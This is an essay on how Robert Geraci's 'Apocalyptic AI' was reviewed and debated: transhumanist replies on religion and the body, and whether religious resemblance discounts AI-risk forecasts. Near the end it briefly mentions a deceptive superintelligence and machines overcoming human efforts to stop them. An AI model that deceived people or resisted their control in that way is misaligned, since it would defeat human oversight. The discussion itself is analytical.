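# Reception and criticism of Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

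## What the book argues and how its first reviewers judged it

Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2010 with the subtitle *Visions of Heaven in Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Virtual Reality*, examines religious hope in modern technology. Geraci, an American scholar of religion then teaching at Manhattan College in New York, writes about scientists and popular writers who expect machines to overtake human intelligence. They hope that people will survive the change through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person, or a copy, lives on there. Geraci argues that these hopes take their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon end and give way to a transformed one. He also calls the modern outlook "Apocalyptic AI".

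Two writers matter most to the argument. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the ideas in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought them to a much larger public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Many who look forward to it are transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Geraci treats Apocalyptic AI as one strand of the transhumanist movement.

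The book grew out of Geraci's journal articles. *Spiritual Robots* (2006) discussed, among other topics, how Buddhist and Shinto ideas make it easier to welcome robots into public life in Japan. In an article also titled *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics.

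The 2008 article was based on texts. For the book, Geraci also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers, held a seminar with students and staff at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and did fieldwork in Second Life, an online world whose users move about and talk in virtual bodies. In *Book Review*, Giulio Prisco (2010), a transhumanist who knew Geraci in Second Life, mentions events that Geraci attended between 2007 and 2009. In the introduction, Geraci describes the book as anthropology, not theology. He wants to know how far Apocalyptic AI has spread and what it does, and he disclaims any interest in whether it is true or morally right.

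The first of the five chapters makes the comparison with ancient apocalypses. The next three examine the outlook in the robotics laboratory, in Second Life, and in philosophy, law and theology. The last turns to the academic study of religion and science, a field in which many scholars hope to reconcile the two. But Geraci writes that research "owes no allegiance to our moral teleologies", so it may find a union of religion and science that nobody finds comforting.

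### The four parts of Apocalyptic AI

The definition in the 2008 article had three elements. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) lists four in the book's definition: a dualistic universe, alienation from the body, a coming world of computation, and humans who enter that world by uploading their minds. The ancient sources for the comparison are Jewish works such as 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, and Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation in the New Testament.

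Dualism here means dividing the world into two opposed kinds and ranking one above the other. In the ancient texts, the two kinds are God's side and the forces of evil. Geraci reads Moravec and Kurzweil as ranking mind above body, machine above biology and software above hardware.

Alienation is the experience of being stuck on the wrong side of that line. The ancient writers lived in a world where evil prevailed and good people suffered for it. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about the brain, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. For Moravec, the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Geraci's parallel holds for the form of the complaint (this world confines us, another will free us) better than for its moral content. The seer of 4 Ezra wants to know why a just God lets the wicked prosper, whereas a poor memory is not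 a wrong that anyone has committed.

In Revelation, the new world comes in two stages. Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years, and then the earth is destroyed and replaced by a New Jerusalem. Millennialism, the expectation of a coming age of peace and plenty on earth, takes its name from those thousand years. Moravec's future also has two stages. Intelligent machines first give humanity a comfortable life that he likens to Eden. Later, minds that have left biology behind spread through the cosmos in what he calls a "Mind Fire", turning matter into thought. Kurzweil describes the same event as the universe "waking up". Geraci and Robinson see obvious influence in the two-stage plan, and it is probably the most telling resemblance in the book, since hope for two better futures in sequence is rarer than hope for one. Still, an engineer could arrive at the same order without Revelation, because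 robots that do chores are easier to build than a copy of a brain.

People need new bodies for the new world. Paul promised the dead glorified bodies fit for God's kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil offer robot bodies at first and virtual ones later. Both men hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy of the pattern is the person. By the same reasoning, they promise that later minds with enough computing power will resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough.

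God's plan guarantees this outcome in the religious version, and evolution guarantees it in the modern one. The modern version has no God, and human beings carry out the work themselves. Moravec relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil includes this in a broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially. The writers Geraci groups together do not all agree on the ending. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy, who also writes about robots, is vague on the matter. The four-part definition describes Moravec and Kurzweil well but the rest of the group less well.

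### Likeness, descent and influence

The book makes three kinds of claim, and a reader can accept one and reject the next. Geraci says that modern ideas about AI resemble ancient apocalyptic ideas, that they came from those ancient ideas, and that they now affect how people spend money, play and argue.

The evidence for the likeness is the side-by-side reading just described. It is supported by the religious terms some of the authors use themselves. Kurzweil, for example, has called his work a spiritual quest and written of the need for a new religion. The broad resemblance is hard to deny, but its significance depends on how one weighs the differences, above all the absence of God and of a judgement of the wicked.

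Geraci (2010) also makes a bolder claim explicitly in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, a journal article from December of the same year: belief in uploading results from pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs, though nobody could have predicted it from a study of ancient Christianity. He argues that these ideas reached robotics mainly through science fiction. Participants in his Carnegie Mellon seminar broadly agreed, and Moravec's first publication on uploading appeared in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. This accounts for the step from science fiction into robotics. The earlier step, from scripture into science fiction, depends much more on Geraci's interpretation of the stories, and similar hopes can arise without borrowing because people in most places want to avoid death.

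Japan is Geraci's best answer to this. If the fear of death were enough to produce Apocalyptic AI, we would expect it to be about as strong in Japan as in the United States, but popular writing on robots in Japan took another direction. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for early industrial robots when factories installed them. However, Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself says that the Japanese work needs considerably more data.

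Geraci did most of his fieldwork for his claim about the influence of Apocalyptic AI, and the evidence for it is uneven. The book argues that sacred promises make a research project attractive to funders. Augsburg's *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, a university course page on the book, highlights his contrast between the physicist Steven Weinberg, an atheist who failed to get a particle collider funded, and the more successful appeals of Apocalyptic AI. There is firmer evidence that at least one official at a funding agency shared these hopes. William Sims Bainbridge, a program director at the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds much basic research, edited volumes from government-sponsored conferences on enhancing human performance and helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that set out to make mind uploading possible.

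It is harder to show that the hopes influenced funding. In the December article, Geraci reports that Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a nanotechnology bill, and he credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on the field. Legislators also had more ordinary reasons to want nanotechnology, including better computer chips and medicines, and the order of events does not show which motives led to the spending.

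Geraci finds mixed evidence of influence within robotics. He concedes that most Western robotics research does not depend on apocalyptic promises and could not. At the Robotics Institute, Moravec's old workplace, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Hobbyists knew the books better. Of the robot enthusiasts who answered his survey, 30 percent had read at least one. He also points to *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine with a circulation above 385,000, which published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Most of its contributors thought the event very distant or impossible, but Geraci counts the report as a sign of influence because the editors found the topic worth debating. This is weak evidence, since magazines also publish special reports to discredit an idea.

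Geraci's most direct testimony comes from residents of Second Life. He says they have adopted Apocalyptic AI as a worldview that gives meaning to what they do there, and that many already wish to live in such a world forever. In his survey, nearly half of the residents valued their online friends as much as their offline ones. This figure is weak support for the thesis, because a person can value online friends without wanting to become software.

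For philosophy, law and theology, the book points to debates about whether machines could be conscious, whether they should have rights and who is responsible for the harm they do. Writers like Moravec contributed to these debates, but philosophers were arguing about machine minds decades before *Mind Children*, so it is difficult to measure how much influence Apocalyptic AI had.

### The reviews

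Only two academic reviews from the book's first years have turned up, neither in a journal of the history of science or of science and technology studies. Fuller scholarly criticism came later, including Syed Mustafa Ali's 2019 essay on race and colonial politics, which Geraci had left out.

The *Journal of Religion and Popular Culture* published a review titled *Apocalyptic AI* (2014) in volume 26, issue 2, pages 267–268. The library record doesn't include the reviewer's name. A bookseller's listing for the 2012 paperback quotes two sentences from the review. In them, the reviewer recommends the book to scholars interested in popular science and religion and suggests parts of it for undergraduate teaching, especially the chapter on virtual reality and video games. Booksellers quote favorable passages, so these sentences don't show what the reviewer disliked.

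The same listing carries praise from David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. This is a promotional endorsement and should not count as a review, though its wording is careful. Touretzky accepts that apocalyptic scenarios have cultural influence, but he still regards them as science fiction and says he does not know when robots with human-like intelligence will appear.

An earlier academic review, by Robert Doede, appeared in *Tradition & Discovery* (volume 38, issue 2, 2011–12, pages 96–99), according to the Polanyi Society's index of the journal. The society is named after Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who held that people know more than they can tell. His idea bears on uploading because if part of what a mind knows can never become explicit data, a brain scan that yields only explicit data will miss that part, and the mind in the computer will not be the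 same one. Geraci's book says little about such obstacles or about the outlook's political opponents, such as Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass. His decision to set aside the question of truth excuses the first gap, but it less easily excuses the second, because he set out to describe the outlook's place in a culture, which includes resistance to it.

Outside the journals, Prisco liked the book very much but thought it overplayed dualism. The bluntest complaint about its evidence came from an ordinary reader, John Carter McKnight, in a 2012 comment on the book site Goodreads. He accepted that transhumanism had affected policy and called that link well documented, but he thought the case for popular influence was overstated and the evidence cherry-picked. According to him, Geraci reports that senior roboticists once loved science fiction and that today's students hardly read it, then concludes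 that science fiction is critically important to robotics. He also objected that Geraci generalizes from a small minority in Second Life to all of it, and then to online gaming in general, while quoting someone who calls World of Warcraft "the new golf".

Geraci seems to have published no answer to McKnight. A fair reply to the point about science fiction is that senior people choose what a laboratory works on, whatever the students read. The point about gamers is harder to answer, especially since the publisher's description claims that Apocalyptic AI has become "the ideology of choice for online gamers". A few transhumanist gatherings in one virtual world are not enough evidence for such a broad claim. Geraci did later examine World of Warcraft alongside Second Life in *Virtually Sacred* (2014).

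## Transhumanist replies: is it a religion, and does it despise the body?

In his book, Geraci classes transhumanism as a new religious movement and says that Apocalyptic AI rests on dualism, two claims that transhumanists could check against their own experience. Most transhumanists who have written on either point were answering someone else and do not mention Geraci. Giulio Prisco is the main exception.

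### What counts as a religion

Geraci knows that transhumanist groups mostly call themselves philosophical or scientific. He counts them as religious anyway, because he follows the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as negotiating what being human means in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition doesn't require a god, and people who hope to become superhuman easily meet it. Geraci also borrows Chidester's phrase "authentic fake", meaning a fraudulent set of practices that still has real religious effects, such as building a community.

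He went further in *The Cult of Kurzweil*, an essay published in Religion Dispatches in early 2011, where he saw "the emergence of a genuine religious tradition". He wrote that it had sacred books, including *Mind Children* and *The Singularity Is Near*, and bodily practices, most of which aim to keep the believer alive until uploading arrives. Kurzweil, for instance, takes hundreds of vitamin supplements.

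Chidester's definition is very broad. Someone who argues that pigs deserve legal rights is also negotiating what it means to be human, and few people would call that a religion. So meeting the definition is weak evidence that transhumanism is a religion. The features in the 2011 essay are a better test, because a movement could lack them. Transhumanism does lack some things most religions have. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline* (2019), a profile of a group that Prisco founded, notes that transhumanists generally have nothing like the personal and emotional support that clergy provide.

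### Prisco accepts the label

In the late 1990s, Prisco joined the mailing list of the Extropians, an early and strongly libertarian transhumanist group. His first thought was that he had found "a powerful new religion for the new millennium". He kept this to himself because he thought he would be thrown off the list for saying it. In his March 2010 review, Prisco accepted Geraci's label and predicted that some transhumanists would "unfriend" him on Facebook, if they hadn't already.

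This testimony comes from inside the community Geraci studied. Prisco had sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main membership body, and Geraci discusses many of his essays in the book. He is therefore well informed, but also one of the transhumanists most likely to agree with Geraci.

Prisco was also a leading figure in the Order of Cosmic Engineers, whose founding Geraci witnessed. The founders announced it in June 2008 at a conference in Second Life on the future of religions, and held its first large meeting that month in the game World of Warcraft. The group fits Geraci's description better than most, since its prospectus sets out a "cosmic quest" that runs from building a community, through mind uploading, to creating new universes.

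Yet the founders called the Order an "unreligion". Van Nedervelde (2008), one of them, said in a talk that it would keep the wholesome social activities and ethical insights of religions and leave out their bad features. He argued that it would then differ so much from a religion that nobody should count it as one. According to the prospectus, members did not want to believe anything on faith. Prisco wrote in 2008 that he would accept the word "religious" if religion meant seeking transcendence, truth, meaning and purpose. His agreement with Geraci therefore depends on a definition of religion about as broad as Chidester's.

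Prisco has kept the label since. In 2010 he launched the Turing Church, the Order's successor, as a "meta-religion" without central doctrine. Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, names Geraci among those who see transhumanism as essentially religious and calls his own way of coping with death "openly religious". He hopes that future engineers will resurrect the dead, because he thinks uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive. This hope is religious but no longer apocalyptic, because he does not expect it to be fulfilled soon.

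Geraci replied only briefly, on his blog, to the transhumanists who refused the label. In a July 2011 post, *singularity snapshots ... hooray for religion!* (Geraci, 2011), he backed Prisco and argued that religion is a tool and, like other tools, "not inherently evil". He added that Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name, regarded it as religious. The first point is a reason not to resent the label, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. The second is stronger evidence, though Huxley's opinion can't establish what a later movement believes.

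### Singularitarians reject it

*Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, by a writer called Singularity Utopia (2011), describes the comparison with religion as a smear. The writer was a Singularitarian, someone who expects the singularity and wants to bring it about or steer it, and thought it would make gods redundant. The article's one good argument is that hoping for a much better world doesn't make someone religious, just as being fast doesn't make a car a cheetah.

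This argument works against anyone who relies on a single shared feature, but Geraci relies on four that occur together, and he proposes how they spread. Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, concedes more. He says that transhumanists want some of the same things as believers, including infinite being and infinite bliss, but pursue them through science and technology. Geraci could accept nearly all of this.

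A fuller list of differences appears in Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. James Hughes, a transhumanist on the political left, directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took the list from Wikipedia's page on Singularitarianism and presumed that a Singularitarian had written it. The list grants that the singularity resembles the Rapture, the moment when many evangelical Christians expect Christ to take believers up from the earth. But it also names ten differences:

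- rationalism
- naturalism
- an uncertain outcome
- a human cause
- dependence on what people do
- no privileges for insiders
- no religious trappings
- no revenge on unbelievers
- no anthropomorphism
- evidence for the belief

Moravec and Kurzweil clearly pass on naturalism.

They do worse on whether the outcome is uncertain. Kurzweil insists that his accelerating trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes compares this with prophecy, in which history also runs its course whatever people do. But Kurzweil also wants people to work at reducing the risks, so they can partly affect how well the singularity goes, even if they can't affect whether it arrives. Many Christians similarly believe that they cannot prevent the end of the world but can prepare for it.

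Other Singularitarians pass this test. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, thinks a disaster with runaway machines is more likely than paradise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute held that the outcome depended on whether programmers made the first superintelligence friendly. Hughes calls this the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism. But if belief in either a fixed or an open outcome can be likened to religion, no view of the outcome could count against the comparison. In his 2016 review, Prisco says that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, not predictions, and that when they say something "will" happen, they are stating an intention.

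As for revenge on unbelievers, Moravec wrote in *Robot* that an entity which "fails to keep up with its neighbors is likely to be eaten". He thought this might be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth. Hughes reads the passage as damnation for late adopters. The passage is grim, but nobody in it is punishing anyone. Survival depends on uploading in time and being able to afford it, not on belief. The list is right that there is no revenge, although there is still privilege in Moravec's future.

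Hughes doesn't defend the list. He thinks transhumanism expresses very old hopes that Enlightenment thinkers redirected into science, but he finds those hopes well beyond Judaism and Christianity. In one Buddhist text, a coming Buddha founds a kingdom without war or want, where people live for 80,000 years. This supports Geraci's claim that transhumanist hopes look religious but weakens his claim that they came from Jewish and Christian sources in particular, because hoping for both a better society and a much longer life is not distinctive enough to identify the source. Hughes includes Geraci's 2008 article in his references but doesn't discuss it.

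### What the members said

Hughes also reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from "human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace, or redemption". Ninety percent denied that there were clear, divinely set limits on what humans should do. Two-thirds were atheists, agnostics, secular humanists or other nontheists. The remaining third claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8 percent who were Christian and 4 percent Buddhist.

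These figures are strong evidence against conscious religiosity, but they don't refute Geraci. He claims that transhumanists' expectations follow an apocalyptic pattern, and people can inherit a pattern without the belief that produced it, as atheists do when they keep a seven-day week. Science fiction, the route Geraci proposes, can pass on the apocalyptic pattern without any theology. He would also expect most members to credit human accomplishment, since God has no part in the modern version.

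Testing for borrowed structure would require asking members what they think will happen, how suddenly and how soon. The 2007 survey included one such question. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical note on the results, Reynolds (2008) reports that almost a third of respondents predicted an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change" by 2040 because of new technology. Most respondents did not predict this, so the apocalyptic timetable describes a large minority of the movement.

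### Believers who welcome the overlap

Religious transhumanists have no reason to find the comparison insulting. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010, and 77 percent of them belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. In a 2006 document that Hughes quotes, the association matched Mormon teaching with transhumanist forecasts, pairing the Millennium with the singularity and glorified bodies with enhanced ones. It also suggested that people may have to resurrect one another, which leaves room for technology to play a part.

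Lincoln Cannon (2011), then the association's president, replied in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* to Matthew Bailey, who had argued in *H+ Magazine* that the singularity is not a religion. Cannon agreed that it is not in itself a religion. Bailey also feared that religious language would make people take the idea less seriously, but Cannon thought that nothing motivates people more than religion if they feel its weight. Cannon (2024) goes further in *A False Account of Transhumanism*, saying that transhumanism often functions as "misrecognized religion" and linking it to theosis, the old Christian teaching that humans should come to share in God's nature.

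The Mormon parallels support Geraci less than they first seem to. They show that Mormon and transhumanist ideas fit together, but believers who wanted a fit went looking for one. Hughes argues that people of any faith could adopt transhumanist goals. If so, a good match with Mormonism is weak evidence of where those goals came from. In the July 2011 post, Geraci himself reported that an evangelical website had decided Jesus predicted the singularity.

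### Good machines and better ones

Prisco's one criticism of the book was its stress on dualism. He thought that setting machines against bodies and software against "meat" might suit a caricature of Apocalyptic AI, but that modern transhumanists draw less sharp distinctions. He considers bodies and brains to be machines already, because they are physical systems that people can in principle understand and improve. He thinks they are good machines and doesn't hate them, but he expects engineers to build better ones.

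"Dualism" has two meanings in this dispute. One is that minds consist of something other than matter. Prisco plainly denies that, and Moravec and Kurzweil's view of the mind as a pattern doesn't require it. The other concerns value, and this is mainly what Geraci objects to. In his December 2010 article he wrote that these authors treat the mind as valuable and the body as "a drag upon it". Prisco's reply is weaker on this point. He says he values the body, but he also looks forward to "much better physical supports for our minds", which implies that the body is replaceable.

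Uploading does assume that a mind can be separated from the body it grew in. If it can't, the computer will hold somebody else or nobody. But uploading doesn't require a mind to exist without any body, just as a song can move from a vinyl record to a hard disk but always needs a physical medium. In 2016 Prisco made his version even more modest, writing that if consciousness depends on special physical properties of brain tissue, engineers will have to build materials with the same properties. Perhaps only living tissue has them, in which case uploading would mean growing another brain.

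None of this requires contempt for the body, just as getting a new hip doesn't require despising the old one. Still, Geraci had good grounds for his reading of the main authors. Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine", and the prospectus of Prisco's own Order called for virtual worlds "suitable for ultimate permanent living". The prospectus also mentioned enhancing bodies, so even there the preference for virtual life was not absolute.

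Cannon is a clearer counterexample. In his 2024 essay replying to the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, he rejects immaterial souls, hopes for an embodied immortality of "flesh and bone", and says that nobody yet knows whether brain emulation will work. His views show that Geraci's definition of Apocalyptic AI is a poor guide to what transhumanists in general think about bodies. They don't refute the definition, because Geraci treats Apocalyptic AI as only one strand of transhumanism.

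Geraci does not appear to have answered the dualism objection in print. His December 2010 article, published nine months after Prisco's review, repeated the claim without addressing the criticism. He could fairly have replied that he was describing Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, and that readers of such books often hold milder views than the writers do.

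## Does a religious origin weaken a technical argument?

Arguments about labels and bodies do not address whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are correct. That depends on how computers, brains and intelligent machines work, and a resemblance to the Book of Revelation is not evidence about any of those. The objection is therefore that a critic who only points out the resemblance has dismissed the technical case without examining it.

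Nobody appears to have published this objection against Geraci by name, and those who make it are answering religious comparisons in general. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Amnon Eden complained that people who dismiss worries about AI as cultish, or as the "Rapture of the Nerds", make the whole debate look illegitimate. He was not trying to shield the idea from criticism, since he had co-edited a 2013 collection in which known critics rebutted each essay on the singularity. He also praised the physicist Eric Chaisson, whose argument can be checked without considering anyone's religion. Chaisson accepts that progress is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but denies that its arrival would be a bigger break than earlier steps in evolution.

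### What Geraci says about the forecasts

Geraci's book does not claim to refute any forecast. In his December 2010 article, he wrote that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter to public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", and noted that many experts find them plausible. He worried that hidden theologies in popular science books were supplying the reasons for funding robotics, and he wanted the public to debate them openly. Much later, in *Religion among Robots*, he treated artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad human-like abilities) as something that may or may not arrive.

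The objection therefore doesn't apply to Geraci's aim, but it does apply to the effect his work can have on readers. He says that belief in uploading comes from apocalyptic religion, and people who hear that a belief comes from religion tend to assume that it doesn't come from evidence. Titles like *The Cult of Kurzweil* encourage this assumption.

In his 2008 article, Geraci argued that science and religion are "neither clearly nor permanently demarcated", because the line between them varies by era and by person. If so, calling a forecast religious doesn't show that it is unscientific, which helps Moravec and Kurzweil. But it also means they can't show that their forecasts aren't religious just by saying that they are scientific. Either way, researchers would still have to find out whether a brain scan could capture a mind.

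### Explaining, discounting and refuting

A genealogical argument traces a belief to its origins. People use such arguments to explain why a belief spread, to lower trust in those who hold it, or to refute it. Only the last use is plainly the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin alone.

The history of cosmology shows why it is a mistake to dismiss a technical argument because of its religious origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later used a radio antenna to detect faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. This evidence did not depend on Lemaître's religion, and it persuaded most of the doubters.

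Explaining why a belief spread does comparatively little to undermine it, because true beliefs have to spread somehow too. Geraci uses genealogy in this way, and others have applied it to politics. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) reviews a book by the science journalist Adam Becker and compares hopes for AI with the alchemists' search for eternal life. Farrell reports that prominent officials in the Biden administration expected something like the singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips. That would be much stronger evidence of influence than Geraci had for nanotechnology, although it rests on off-the-record conversations. Farrell agrees with Becker that the visions are "not inherently stupid". He recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists'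 fear of damnation helped to create modern capitalism, an effect that does not depend on whether hell exists.

It is sometimes reasonable to trust a claim less because of its origin. If a friend recommends a stock and then admits that the tip came from a horoscope, you have good reason to trust the tip less, although the stock may still go up. The horoscope's tip didn't depend on the company's prospects, and your friend had no other reason to believe it.

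A religious genealogy of AI weakens a technical forecast only if two conditions hold. The apocalyptic tradition would have to produce the forecast whether or not the forecast was true, and the forecasters would have to rely on that tradition in place of reasons that other people can check. Moravec meets the second condition only in part. Science fiction may have given him the idea of uploading, but he also relied on Moore's law, a trend that engineers had measured. The step from faster chips to a copied person has much less support, and it is fair to suspect that he relied on hope for that step.

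Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, discounts selectively in this way in his February 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He uses the phrase "genealogical undermining" for attacks on an idea's rational standing through its origins. His main example is Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was a secularized version of Christian teaching about the end of history.

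Moynihan prefers Hans Blumenberg's 1964 reply, which was that people came to believe in worldly progress partly because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to where history was going, and when its own answer failed, they used progress as a replacement. On this account, people did not take the idea of progress from Christianity, but they are tempted to stretch it until it answers everything the old religion promised to answer.

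In the case of AI, Moynihan sees the stretching in the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would settle every question of value and bring history to a perfect final state, and he thinks people should be wary of that hope. He doesn't view the danger with the same suspicion, and says that "the risks are very real".

### An attempt to rank AI below climate change

In 2022, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies made the most thorough attempt to use Geraci's work as a reason to discount claims about AI risk. The student's essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, criticized the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, and about 0.1 percent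 from climate change.

The student reasoned as follows:

- Predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record, so any group making a new one must show why it deserves more trust.
- Climate scientists can show this. All 17 climate models in one review, published between 1970 and 2000, correctly projected warming, and 10 of them got the amount about right.
- AI researchers can't, because they have no comparable data and have repeatedly promised too much.
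- Their predictions also share a history with Christian apocalypticism, as Geraci showed, and this helps to explain why they keep failing.

The student concluded that Ord had no good grounds for ranking AI so high and that effective altruists should put climate change first. But the student still called AI a very real risk, mainly because companies were handing decisions to automated systems that pursue profit. In the comments, the student wrote that the religious parallel was not proof against AI risk, only a reason to find it less credible.

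Several commenters attacked the comparison with climate science. One, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, pointed out that environmentalism has its own strong apocalyptic streak. The student answered that climate change has no virtual heaven and no single being who remakes the world. The commenter's better point was that many intermediate predictions about both the climate and the speed of AI progress have come true, while the catastrophe has not happened in either case. Another commenter doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction. This is a serious problem for the ranking, because Ord's figures are about existential catastrophe, and an excellent record of predicting temperatures doesn't show that 0.1 percent is too low.

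A commenter also asked whether describing the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured the warming, made a scientist more like a prophet. Physicists took almost a century to confirm the gravitational waves that Einstein predicted in 1916. A forecast can have good theory behind it before it has a track record. The comparison with religion can't show whether the theory of AI risk is that good.

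The general record of doomsday predictions is also less informative than it looks. As the student acknowledged at the start of the essay, nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would see only failed predictions even if extinction were fairly likely.

Geraci's work and Ord's also differ in subject, since Geraci described a hope and Ord a disaster. Eden distinguishes a singularity that produces enhanced humans, which is usually a utopia, from one that produces independent machines, which is often a threat. Moynihan draws a similar line between apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs, and extinction, after which the universe carries on with nobody left to care about good or evil. Some people, including Yudkowsky, hold both the hope and the fear. But showing that uploading resembles resurrection does not show that Ord's warning resembles anything in Revelation.

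### Do AI forecasts keep failing?

The student's examples of failure were real. In 1973 James Lighthill reported to the British government that researchers were deeply disappointed by what AI had achieved in 25 years. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation project, which ended in 1992 having achieved little. Grba writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that AI researchers have tended to make bold predictions since the field's early days, and blames vague theory and the temptation to profit from excitement.

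Even in 2022, however, a commenter listed recent forecasts that had been too cautious, including some about when a program would beat a top Go player. The student conceded that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. Since then, the premise has become much harder to defend. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, earning gold-medal scores. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle. Although their dates were off by decades, the early researchers were right that machines could do difficult intellectual work.

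Ord relied on a more demanding forecast, from a survey in which AI researchers gave on average a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI systems still fall short of skilled people at some kinds of work, including much open-ended research. With 35 years to go, it is too early to judge the forecast.

None of this settles whether the forecasts that sound most religious are right. An AI system's skill at mathematics doesn't show that anyone could scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, or that the program would be the same person. For capable machines to cause human extinction, their goals would also have to conflict with human survival, and they would have to overcome people's efforts to stop them.

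### How much could a resemblance matter?

The following calculation is an illustration with made-up ratios, not an estimate. Start from Ord's 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that a false forecast of catastrophe is twice as likely as a true one to resemble religion. Noticing the resemblance should then double the odds against the forecast, to 1 to 18, which is a probability of about 5 percent. Larger ratios lower it further:

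| How much likelier the resemblance is in a false forecast | Probability after noticing it |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 2 times | about 5% |
| 10 times | about 1% |
| 111 times | 0.1% |

The resemblance to religion would therefore have to be 111 times as common among false forecasts of catastrophe as among true ones to lower Ord's estimate of the risk from AI to his estimate for climate change. Even if every false forecast sounded religious, fewer than one true forecast in a hundred could sound religious too. That is hard to believe, because floods, plagues and famines are real dangers that also appear in the Bible. Climate warnings can sound apocalyptic as well, and if they deserve a similar discount, the gap between the two risks hardly changes.

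The calculation also assumes that Ord hadn't already allowed for the resemblance when he chose 10 percent. If he had, a second discount would count the same evidence twice. His 10 percent is one philosopher's judgement and may be wrong, and a person who thinks the case for dangerous AI is bad can reject that estimate without mentioning religion.

Someone could still give AI forecasts much less credence by treating them as ordinary members of a very unreliable class. Briggs (2022) wrote in *The AI messiah* that the claim that a superintelligent AI will soon transform the world resembles religious claims of an approaching apocalypse. One forum member replied that people working on AI risk reason better than most millenarians, because they invite criticism and check how often their predictions come true. This difference is relevant if it is real, but members of a group are poor judges of whether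 their own group reasons better. Another respondent asked which claims Briggs was counting. That question matters more, since a class of religious prophecies will have a much worse record than one that also includes warnings about epidemics and nuclear accidents.

### Calling AI risk a religion, 2023 to 2026

Critics of AI risk have kept using the comparison, and at least one recent writer, Ruby Thelot, relies on Geraci. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Thelot cites his 2008 article and lays out six stages of an end-times story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in warnings about AI and infers that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". No reply to the essay seems to have appeared.

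Geraci did not draw this inference, and the six stages can't support it. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists finding a way to divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one to practice. A well-founded warning can therefore fit the pattern, so fitting it is a poor reason to ignore a warning. Some of the parallels are also loose. Thelot likens a deceptive superintelligence to the Antichrist, but as Eden had explained, serious writers on the subject fear machines that are indifferent to people, not machines that hate them. Thelot's worry that only a wealthy few would enjoy the promised future doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

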